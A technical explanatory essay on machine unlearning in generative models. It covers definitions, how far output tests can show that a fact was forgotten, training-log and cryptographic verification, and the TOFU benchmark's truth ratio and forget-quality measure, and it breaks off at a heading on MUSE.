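# Can a generative model's outputs show that it has unlearned specific information?

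## What it means to say a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something a trained model has learned, such as a person's private data or the text of a novel, without retraining the model from scratch. Suppose a company trains a language model on a huge collection of web pages, including a short biography of the botanist Ilona Marsh that correctly gives her birthplace as Tartu, Estonia. When asked where Marsh comes from, the model answers "Tartu". Marsh asks the company to make the model forget this. The company alters the model, tells her that the model has unlearned her birthplace, and attaches as evidence a test in which it answered "I don't know".

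An output test uses only what the model returns, whether text, images or the probabilities it gives to words. How much it proves depends on what a company means by "unlearned", and researchers do not agree on its meaning.

### Why nobody can simply delete the fact

A generative model, which produces text or images, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. This repeats over an enormous number of passages. Marsh's biography makes small changes to weights that other passages have changed too. An employee therefore can't find and erase it as they could a row in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can remove an example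 from the training data before training, but has no clean way to find it in the weights afterwards.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) investigates how two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, retrieve single facts. These models process text in a series of stages called layers. The researchers gave a model the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers they replaced the internal state for the name with the state that "Bill Gates" produces, then checked whether the answer was still "German". If it was, the model did not need those layers for that fact. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one other set of layers. The experiment covers only one-word answers, and it maps the route of a computation,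 which is not quite the same as where the fact is stored. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a method that blocks the usual route to "Tartu" may leave another open.

People ask for unlearning for different reasons, which call for different results. Someone like Marsh may invoke a legal right to erasure. A publisher wants a model to stop reproducing a book. Safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Bogen and colleagues observe that controlling outputs may be irrelevant to a complaint that a company used personal data without consent, whereas outputs are nearly all that matters for weapons knowledge.

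### The formal definition

The usual definition is based on the model that the company would have had if it had never used the biography. The training data $D$ consists of the forget set $F$, which the model should lose (here, the biography), and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$, which is everything else. A retrained model is one that the developer trains from scratch on $R$ alone.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write $\Theta_D$ for the original model, $\Theta_R$ for the retrained one and $\Theta' = \mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)$ for the unlearned model, the one that comes out of an unlearning method whether or not the method worked. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models, which the symbol $\mathcal{L}$ denotes. Unlearning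 is exact if, for every $D$ and every $F$ within it,

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

It is approximate if the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

One popular way to measure the distance comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a single record can affect a result. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

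$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no kind of model may be more than about 10.5 percent likelier to come out of one procedure than out of the other. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to compare either weights or behavior, as long as the standard of comparison is always the retrained model.

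Retraining trivially meets the exact definition, but repeating it for every request is far too expensive for a large model. Some methods reduce the expense by organizing training so that only part of it needs repeating, but the developer has to plan for that before training begins. In practice, most unlearning therefore adjusts a finished model or adds components around it.

### Removal, suppression and the common methods

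Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that researchers often conflate. Removal eliminates the forget set's influence on the weights. Suppression makes the model less likely to express the information, whether or not the information remains. They also argue that removal does not guarantee suppression. They cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. Its developers used no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognizable Mickey because the data included people's own photographs with the character in them.

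The common methods mostly aim at suppression. Gradient ascent reverses training, shifting the weights so that the text of Marsh's biography becomes less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this soon ruins a model and turns its outputs to gibberish, because the push does not weaken once the text is improbable. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), weakens the push as the text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes representation misdirection (RMU) as pushing the model's internal states toward a random direction when it processes the forget set and holding them near their old values on other text. Refusal training trains the model on questions about Marsh paired with replies like "I don't know". A filter leaves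 the weights alone and blocks certain questions or answers.

According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change a model's weights share the assumption that its answers to a set of test questions sufficiently indicate what knowledge is left in it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. It concludes from comparisons of methods that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

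### The quarrel over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of an exactly specified forget set, with a model retrained without that set as the standard. By that definition, a refusal or a low score is not enough to call any of these methods unlearning. They argue that much of what is called unlearning is really a policy about outputs, and that the scope of such policies is vague. "Forget Stephen King", for example, might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or talk about the films. Under the looser usage, a model that refuses every question would also look better than the ideal, because it scores zero on matching the forgotten answers, while a retrained model would still get some of them partly right.

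Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning data without the right to use them, and the model becomes better at mathematics without memorizing any of the text. The developer must then unlearn the data. If the model refuses the questions in that data set but keeps the skill, it would pass a test on those questions even though the data still shape what it can do.

One objection they consider is that if exposure is the only danger, it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree that this is often true, but would call that goal non-disclosure. Another is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for the comparison. They reply that developers should then name a substitute for the retrained model or claim less. That reply is fair, but it means that few outsiders could ever check whether a deployed model has unlearned something in the strict sense.

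In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis but use nearly opposite terms. They call "untraining" what Yoon and colleagues call unlearning, and reserve "unlearning" for using a few examples to remove the whole concept or behavior behind them. Their standard for unlearning is a model trained without any example of that concept. This is closer to what Marsh wants, but it is harder to specify because, as they concede, a developer may be unable to list every such example. Both groups ask authors to state which data the comparison model must never have had, which the company's letter to Marsh did not do.

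### Four things the company might mean

The company's sentence could be any of four claims. *Silence* means that the model does not output "Tartu" when someone asks in a given way. *Resistance* means that nobody with a given kind of access, such as a chat window or a full copy of the weights, can get "Tartu" out of the model. *Equivalence* means that the model behaves like the retrained model, and *absence* means that its weights no longer encode the birthplace. Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the rest are false.

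Suppose the company installed a filter that blocks any answer containing "Tartu". The filter achieves silence when a user asks the plain question. It doesn't achieve resistance, because a user can still get the answer by having the model use the town's old German name, Dorpat. It doesn't achieve absence either, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Even without a filter, a model can also contain all of the information when its outputs reveal none of it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as two parts, a backbone that turns the input into internal states and a decoder that turns those states into words. It shows mathematically that an insensitive decoder can make the amount of information in the outputs very small, while the amount in the internal states depends only on the backbone and stays above a fixed minimum. An engineer with the weights might then recover all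 of the information even if a chat user could get none of it.

Refusal training tends to break equivalence. A retrained model would treat Marsh like any other obscure botanist, and quite possibly guess a town when asked for her birthplace. If the unlearned model outputs "I don't know" about Marsh but guesses freely about her colleagues, the company's own evidence counts against equivalence. Gradient ascent that has gone too far also breaks equivalence, even if it has removed the birthplace, because the model can no longer write normal sentences, as a retrained model would.

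The absence of information from a model's weights does not guarantee that the model will resist attempts to elicit it. A user can tell the model that Marsh lived as a child in the town with Estonia's oldest university and ask which town that is. The model will answer "Tartu" even if its weights hold nothing about her, because the user supplied the link between her and the town.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks some of these meanings by strength. The weakest is behavioral suppression, which holds only against people who question the model in ordinary ways. Next is reduced influence on the model's internal states. The strongest is equivalence to a retrained model, which the survey treats as a defense against every attacker, including one who has the weights. But even a retrained model sometimes gives the answer. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses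 with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on biographies of invented authors with the forget set left out. A considerable portion of its responses still contained the target knowledge, including answers that would be hard to guess. The suggested cause is that the remaining biographies resemble the missing ones. A leak, meaning an output that reveals information from the forget set, therefore does not by itself show that a model differs from the retrained one.

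### A fact is not a document

The most common reason for that combination is that the same information also appears outside the forget set. Suppose a newspaper profile of Marsh and a conference program also mention Tartu, and the company puts only the biography in the forget set. The retrained model learns the birthplace from the other two pages, so a perfectly unlearned model should also answer "Tartu". If it can't, the unlearning removed too much.

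*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning when the data to be forgotten shares facts with the data to be kept. The researchers invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more who appear only there. The researchers treated one document as the forget set. On a scale that measures overlap with the correct answers, a model retrained without that document scored 5.2 on facts found only there and 98.3 on the shared facts. All nine unlearning methods they tried kept too much of what should have gone, scoring between 24.3 and 55.1, and lost too much of what should have stayed, scoring between 33.5 and 74.0. The exact scores depend on when the researchers stopped each method.

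With real data, even finding the documents to forget is hard. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching stretches in at least 147 documents. Elsewhere on the web, the lyrics turned up in a Python file and in a restaurant review. A collection can also contain parts of a text written later. About a fifth of one recent song by The Weeknd matched the older collection, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. They also used a keyword search to choose the forget set for 50 works and applied a variant of NPO to six models. On average, the models could then reproduce 21.4 percent fewer passages word for word from the works in the request, and 23.4 percent fewer from works that nobody had asked to suppress.

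A birthplace is harder to search for than a lyric because pages can convey it in many different wordings. The pages that mention it also contain other information. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which a single fact was harder to unlearn when a passage mixed it with material the model should keep. If the company adds the newspaper profile to Marsh's forget set, the definition requires the model to lose everything else it learned only from that profile, perhaps including the plants she discovered, which she never asked anyone to forget.

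## What theory says outputs can prove

Suppose Marsh asks the model where she was born, and it answers with the right street and house number. Her question did not contain them, nobody could guess them, and the model cannot search the web, so the weights must still encode them. If the model answers "I don't know", she learns much less, because the address may be gone, or the weights may still encode it and her question failed to bring it out.

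### How much a silence is worth

Call a fact retained if the weights still encode it, whatever page the model learned it from. An output test has a catch rate $s$, the share of retained facts that it exposes, and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of absent facts that the model gets right anyway, for instance by luck. If the model passes, meaning that it leaks nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new odds of retention:

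$$\frac{P(\text{retained}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{retained})}{P(\text{absent})}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

A leak multiplies the odds by $s/f$ instead.

Suppose Marsh starts with even odds that the model retains her birthplace, and the test's false alarm rate is 2 percent. If the test catches 90 percent of retained facts, a pass multiplies those odds by $0.10/0.98$, which lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If the test catches only 20 percent, the factor is $0.80/0.98$ and the chance is still about 45 percent, so the pass barely changes her estimate. A leak on the same weak test would have raised the chance to 91 percent.

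Even odds may favor the company, because most common unlearning methods aim to suppress information. The table also covers someone who starts out 90 percent sure that the model retains the fact.

| Catch rate of the test | Chance of retention after a pass, starting from 50% | After a pass, starting from 90% | After a leak, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 88% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 48% | 98% |
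| 99% | 1% | 8% | 98% |

These figures are hard to use because a company seldom knows its catch rate. To measure it, the company would need models that it knew still retained the fact after unlearning. Measuring it on the original model gives a number that is far too high. The original model answers the plain question with "Tartu" nearly every time, but refusal training works by stopping that question from getting the answer.

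The false alarm rate also varies with the fact. For a street address it is practically zero. A model with only Marsh's Estonian nationality to go on might answer "Tartu", Estonia's second-largest city, one time in five. If the test also exposes only one in five retained facts, then $s/f = 1$, and the answer "Tartu" is no evidence that the model retained the fact.

More tests help if they miss retained facts for different reasons. If two tests each catch 90 percent of retained facts and miss independently of each other, passing both would lower the chance that the model retains the information about Marsh from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But if the model refuses whenever her name appears, two questions that both contain her name will miss together, and passing the second adds no evidence. A second access path, such as a question that describes her without naming her, is usually more informative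 than a rewording that meets the same refusal. Repeating one question many times is a separate case, and statisticians can work out bounds for it.

### A fact that never reaches the output

The theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* is meant to show that, for some models, no output test, however thorough, could detect all the information the model retains.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it has a context $C$, which is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. All the layers except the last turn this context into a hidden state $R$, a list of $d$ numbers. The final layer multiplies $R$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

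$$V = WR + b.$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model draws the next token $Z$ from them:

$$P(Z=i)=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^5$, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Now suppose the hidden state can move in a direction $v$ for which $Wv$ has the same value $\lambda$ for every token. Moving $R$ along $v$ then shifts all the scores equally and changes no probability. Nobody could use outputs to tell apart two models whose hidden states differ only in their position along $v$, even if one position stood for Tartu and the other for Tallinn.

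The theorem also covers directions that come close to this. A direction $v$ of length 1 is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if some number $\lambda$ exists for which every entry of $Wv$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda$. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact. The proof splits the hidden state into parts:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

Here $r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given value of the fact, $\zeta$ is random variation around that position, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $\zeta$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, and $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both the context and the fact, then

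$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, a measure of spread that equals the variance when the distribution is normal.

The first bound applies to someone who can read the hidden state. They see the position along $v$, which is the signal $\mu_S$ plus the noise $\zeta$, and they can learn more about the fact when the values of $\mu_S$ are more spread out relative to the noise. The second bound applies to someone who sees only the next token. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, changing the fact's value changes the token scores by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two values' positions along $v$, so the probabilities barely change.

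For example, let $\mu_S$ be normally distributed with variance 15, and let $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The hidden state then carries at least 2 bits about the fact, enough to identify one of four equally likely answers. The next token carries at most about 0.002 bits. An engineer could reduce $\varepsilon$ further by changing only the final layer, which would not change the 2-bit bound.

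The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. An ordinary language model always produces the same hidden state from the same context, so it lacks the random variation the theorem requires. The first bound also requires a fact that varies continuously, as the coordinates of a sentence's meaning might. A birthplace comes from a finite list of towns, so its entropy power is zero and the bound guarantees zero bits. Only the second quantity takes the context as known, so the two quantities are not strictly comparable.

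These objections do not undermine the exact case. If $Wv$ has the same value for every token, two hidden states that differ only along $v$ give identical outputs, with or without noise and for any kind of fact. This proves that a model can hold something that no output test will find.

Real unlearned models may not be like this. Llama 2 7B, one of the models in the paper, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A direction in the hidden state with exactly no effect on the output would have to satisfy 32,000 equations with only 4,096 unknowns, which an ordinary matrix does not allow. Directions with almost no effect are easier to find, but only experiments can show whether unlearning hides facts in them. The same paper uses probes to look for hidden facts. A fact hidden this way would matter only to people who will obtain the weights or to whom the company has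 promised that the fact is absent from the model.

### The same weights from different data

A full copy of the weights might reveal whether the model retains Marsh's birthplace, but it still might not reveal whether the company trained the model on her biography.

Suppose two websites carry identical copies of the biography, and the company trained on the copy from the first. Training on the second copy at the same point would have produced exactly the same weights. The weights therefore cannot show which copy the company used, and neither can the outputs, since the model computes them from the weights.

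Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) extend this argument to data sets that contain no copies in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. One friend wants a brick back, and another friend has an unused, identical one. The builder could hand over the spare and leave the castle unchanged, which raises the question of whether that counts as returning the first friend's brick.

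The mathematics rests on the way training uses examples. Each step takes a batch of $b$ examples, works out how each one would change the weights $w$, and applies the average:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i).$$

$L$ measures the model's error on an example $x_i$, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A batch affects the new weights only through its average gradient, and different batches can have nearly the same average.

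How closely the updates from two batches match depends on the batch size. If the examples are random draws from one source, the chance that a batch's average update lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the overall mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$, where $b$ is the batch size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the update from a single example. With $\sigma^2=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $b=10{,}000$, that chance is at most 1 percent, so two batches with no example in common would produce updates within 0.2 of each other at least 98 percent of the time. For any tolerance above zero, the probability of a match approaches 1 as batches grow. Thudi and colleagues also tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Using batches of 1,000 images that left out a chosen image, they reproduced training steps that had included it, with an error in the weights of about one millionth.

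Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not well defined as a property of weights, because a model that has unlearned an image and one that has not could have the same weights. This is a sound objection to treating a small distance between an unlearned model's weights and a retrained model's as proof of unlearning. It is a weaker objection to the formal definition, because that definition already concerns procedures. It compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce, and a finished model is a single draw from one of those distributions. Thudi and colleagues answer that a different choice of batches could also reproduce the whole distribution, so a definition must restrict how training may proceed as well.

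An engineer may still be able to find "Tartu" in the weights, since the argument concerns only where a model's contents came from. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) sorts methods of checking unlearning into those that examine a model's behavior and those that examine its parameters. Neither kind of method can show which data the company used from the finished model alone, so Marsh needs evidence about the process that produced it.

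### What a training log certifies

The obvious evidence is a log of the retraining, which records the weights at successive points and the batches used between them. A checker loads the weights from one point, repeats the next step on the recorded batch and measures how far the result is from the logged weights. If every step matches, and training started from random weights, the log shows that training on data without Marsh's biography can produce the model.

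The steps never match perfectly on all machines, because computers round numbers and the order in which a graphics chip adds them affects the result. A checker must therefore allow some error. Thudi and colleagues argue that this makes a log unreliable too, because a developer who has the original log could replace the record with other data and stay within the allowed error.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much error arises when training steps are recomputed without any forgery. They trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and recomputed each recorded step ten times. At ordinary precision, the largest error from recomputation was about one millionth. Published methods for substituting a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as those from recomputation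 at that precision. In one low-precision number format, the ratio fell to about 100.

Substituting a single example in a large batch is easier because the other examples stay the same. At best, this substitution produced errors no larger than normal ones, but only in the low-precision format, and the results varied greatly during training. A developer who wanted to hide the use of Marsh's biography would have to succeed at every training step that included it. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forged logs would not fool a checker who knows the normal level of error.

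That level is hard to know. For one model, it was about $10^{-8}$ when the same kind of chip repeated the calculation and $10^{-7}$ when a different kind did. In a mode meant to remove random variation, the error fell to zero on the same kind of chip but rose to $10^{-6}$ on a different kind. A checker who set the limit from their own machine could reject a genuine log. Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error, which is feasible only if the checker has the original hardware and software.

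Substitution should also be difficult in theory. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study the set of data points that would change the weights as a given record does, to within $\epsilon$. They prove that, under certain conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. With $d=12$ and $r=2$, making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of 100,000. A randomly drawn record will almost never serve as a substitute, and a deliberately built one should look odd enough for a statistical test to detect.

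This result applies better to measurements and images than to web text. The proof assumes that data points are not concentrated in a few places, but web pages often contain the same text. For a popular lyric or a widely copied biography, another page in the same collection may serve as a substitute.

Thudi and colleagues expect that checking a training run would cost too much for an ordinary user, and suggest that a regulator could do it. Just storing the log of a run would be a burden. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so saving them after each of 100,000 steps would require 1.4 petabytes. The checker would also need to see the training data, which companies rarely share.

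### Cryptographic proofs of unlearning

A cryptographic proof can let a checker verify how a model was trained without seeing the data or repeating the training. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), the company first publishes hashes of its model and its data. A hash is a short fingerprint for which nobody can feasibly find a second matching input. The company then proves that it produced the model by running an agreed training procedure on the hashed data.

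When Marsh asks for deletion, the company runs an agreed unlearning procedure and proves that it did so correctly. It also moves her record's fingerprint to a list of deleted records and gives her a proof that it is on that list. Every later proof of training must show that none of the newly added records is on the list, so Marsh can check that the company has not added her record back in an update.

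The guarantee covers a record, which consists of the data plus an identifier. If the company receives the same biography again under another identifier, the system treats it as new. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem out of scope, partly because two honest people may submit the same data.

The guarantee also doesn't establish that the agreed procedure removes the information. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested three procedures on a linear regression, one of the simplest models, deleting ten of its 100 data points. Proving that they had fully retrained the model took almost five minutes. Proving that they had subtracted the updates recorded for the deleted points took a little over two minutes. Proving that they had run a form of gradient ascent, which may only suppress the information, took 53 seconds. For a tiny neural network, proving the original training alone took 24 minutes.

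*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs of retraining with a source of randomness that outsiders can check, so that the company cannot choose convenient batches. In the paper's tests, proving a single training step on 50 examples takes 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, and anyone can verify the proof in 0.2 seconds. The time to produce a proof grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 100,000 steps would take about 26 hours. This network has a few dozen weights, while a language model has billions.

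Random batches do not solve the problem of copies, because a copy of the deleted example affects the weights whichever batch it lands in. Wang and colleagues therefore also have the company prove whether any other example affects the weights in almost exactly the same way. What should happen to such an example is as much a legal question as a technical one, because it may belong to someone who wants the model to keep it.

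Special hardware offers a way to prove unlearning with less computation. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that runs training in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about which program it ran. To reduce the computation needed for retraining, the system divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. It also ties later predictions to the retrained model, so Marsh knows that this is the model answering her. She has to trust the chip maker as well as the mathematics, and the design does not defend against every known attack on enclaves. The widely used version of the enclave left only about 94 megabytes for applications, so the system has to keep most of its data outside and check it on the way in.

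Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) report in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that models have passed output checks with their internals unchanged, which suggests that these checks can't replace more demanding methods.

### If behavior is all that matters

One could object that hidden facts and training histories don't matter if we care only about a model's behavior. On this view, a model has unlearned the biography if, for every possible input, it gives each output the same probability as the retrained model would. A fact that the final layer cannot express then does no harm, because it never affects an answer. It also doesn't matter which of two data sets produced the weights, since models with identical weights behave identically.

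This definition is reasonable, and the formal definition permits it because its measure of distance can compare behavior. If a company adopts it, outputs alone determine whether a model has unlearned the information. It suits a model that people can use only by sending inputs through a chat window. It is less suitable for a model with published weights, because anyone can train that model further or attach a new final layer, and two models that answer alike today may respond differently to those changes.

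A tester can try only a tiny fraction of "every possible input", because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{90}$ different prompts of just 20 tokens. If a large random sample shows no difference between the two models, differences must be rare among prompts of that kind. But someone who wants Marsh's birthplace will not pick prompts at random, and may spend a week looking for a rare one that reveals it.

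*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) nevertheless defends tests that use only inputs and outputs, because outside auditors often have nothing else. It concedes that such tests can be less thorough unless knowledge of the system's structure guides the choice of inputs. In its method, the tester diagrams how the inputs influence the prediction and then changes selected inputs. The average change in the prediction estimates how much the model still relies on the targeted information, and unlearning counts as complete if the estimate falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more cases of incomplete unlearning but also produces more false alarms. The result also depends on the diagram, because the tester has no reason to try an access path that is missing from it.

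As with retention, the evidence for equivalence to a retrained model is asymmetric. One clear difference in behavior refutes equivalence, but matching answers only make it more likely, however many there are. To identify a difference or a match, the tester has to know how the retrained model would have answered, and nobody has trained such a model for a large deployed one.

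## Benchmarks that compare the model with one never trained on the data

Researchers can make a comparison model without retraining from scratch if they are the ones who teach the model the facts. They take a finished model that has never been trained on certain texts and fine-tune it on them, which means training it a little further. They give a second copy the same extra training without the forget set. That copy serves as the retrained model, although the researchers repeat only the fine-tuning, which is the last stage of training and takes the least compute.

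### TOFU's invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. At first, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers worried that these patterns came from text other models had also learned from, so they fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books. Since the invented authors appear nowhere else, the researchers know that a model that has learned about them did so from this dataset.

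TOFU fine-tunes two fairly small models on 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors. This raised Llama 2 7B's score on ROUGE, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 answers) and keep the rest. Each forget set has a comparison model retrained without that data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

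Maini and colleagues had in mind someone like Marsh, a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. But their models learned about TOFU's fictitious authors at the end of training, in five passes over short questions and answers. A commercial model might have been trained on Marsh's biography once, early on, among billions of other pages. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a controlled experiment, so a method that succeeds on TOFU may not work in her case.

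### The truth ratio

A model may stop outputting a fact and still give it a much higher probability than any alternative. TOFU's main measure therefore uses probabilities. For each question $q$, the researchers take a paraphrase $c$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $w_1,\dots,w_5$ of the same form, and compute the truth ratio:

$$R=\frac{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(w_i\mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c\mid q)^{1/|c|}}.$$

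Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Taking the $|c|$-th root makes long and short answers comparable. If a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.006, the tenth root of that probability is about 0.60, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The researchers use a paraphrase because fine-tuning made the original wording unusually probable.

One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. With made-up probabilities, the calculation could go like this:

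| Model | Correct answer, paraphrased | Wrong answers, average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Retrained | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Unlearned too far | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The original model favors the correct genre, and the retrained model has no reason to favor any. The last model avoids the correct genre in particular, which a model that had never learned it would have no reason to do.

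### From truth ratios to forget quality

A single ratio proves little, because a retrained model may happen to favor historical fiction. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. They then compare the two sets of ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test looks for the value of $x$ at which these shares differ most:

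$$D=\max_x\,|F_U(x)-F_R(x)|.$$

Suppose 22 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios are at most 0.8, compared with 12 of the retrained model's 40. The gap between the two fractions at 0.8 is $0.55-0.30=0.25$. If the gap is no larger at any other value, $D=0.25$.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU's name for this p-value is "forget quality". With $n$ answers from each model, and unless $D$ is very small, it is roughly

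$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

For 40 answers and a gap of 0.25, $p$ is about 0.16. By convention, a difference counts as detected only if $p$ is below 0.05, so this model passes.

### What a pass is worth

TOFU counts a high p-value as a pass, which means only that the test detected no difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the data. A test with less data is less likely to detect a difference, so it is easier to pass. In most research, by contrast, scientists hope for a low p-value and have to collect enough data to get one.

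| Authors to forget | Answers from each model | Largest gap that passes | p-value for a gap of 0.25 | Facts that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.000007 | 27 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.00000000003 | 38 |

The last column assumes that the unlearned model clearly favors the truth on that many questions, that the retrained model does so on none, and that the two models otherwise match. As the forget set grows, the share of facts a model can retain and still pass the test falls, but the number of facts rises.

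When a company handles several people's requests together, this test can miss a failure that affects only one of them. Suppose Marsh is one of 20 people in a forget set with 20 facts each, and the unlearned model retains every fact about her and none about the rest. The gap is then at most 20 out of 400, or 0.05, and the p-value is about 0.70. The company could truthfully report an excellent forget quality while the model still favored all the correct answers about Marsh. To show that the two models are alike, the company would have to name the largest gap it considers acceptable and show, for each person separately, that the real gap is smaller.

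None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B scored above 0.01 for forget quality on the two-author task. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99. With 40 answers from each model, 0.99 is the p-value for a gap of 0.10, so the model could still retain four facts. The method adjusts the original model's token scores with those of a helper model while it generates an answer. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as external filters because the underlying weights do not change. A model can therefore score close to the maximum of 1 even if nothing has been removed from its weights.

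A failure can also be misread, because forget quality measures a difference from the retrained model, and that difference need not be knowledge of the forgotten facts. As a check on their measure, Maini and colleagues compared the retrained models with three models that had not undergone unlearning. On the 20-author task, the model trained on all the authors got a p-value of about $10^{-19}$, and so did a model with random weights. The ordinary Llama 2 7B, which had not been trained on any of the authors, got 0.003 on that task and 0.03 on the 10-author task, so it failed both. A likely reason is that the retrained models had learned the style of the answers from the remaining authors.

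Maini and colleagues also warn that a ruined model's truth ratios may resemble those of the retrained model if it assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Some versions of their models reached a high forget quality on the 10-author task while losing much of their other ability. One unlearned model ended a sentence about an author's career with "running running running". TOFU therefore also reports model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. A single score near zero makes this mean low.

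### MUSE and membership inference

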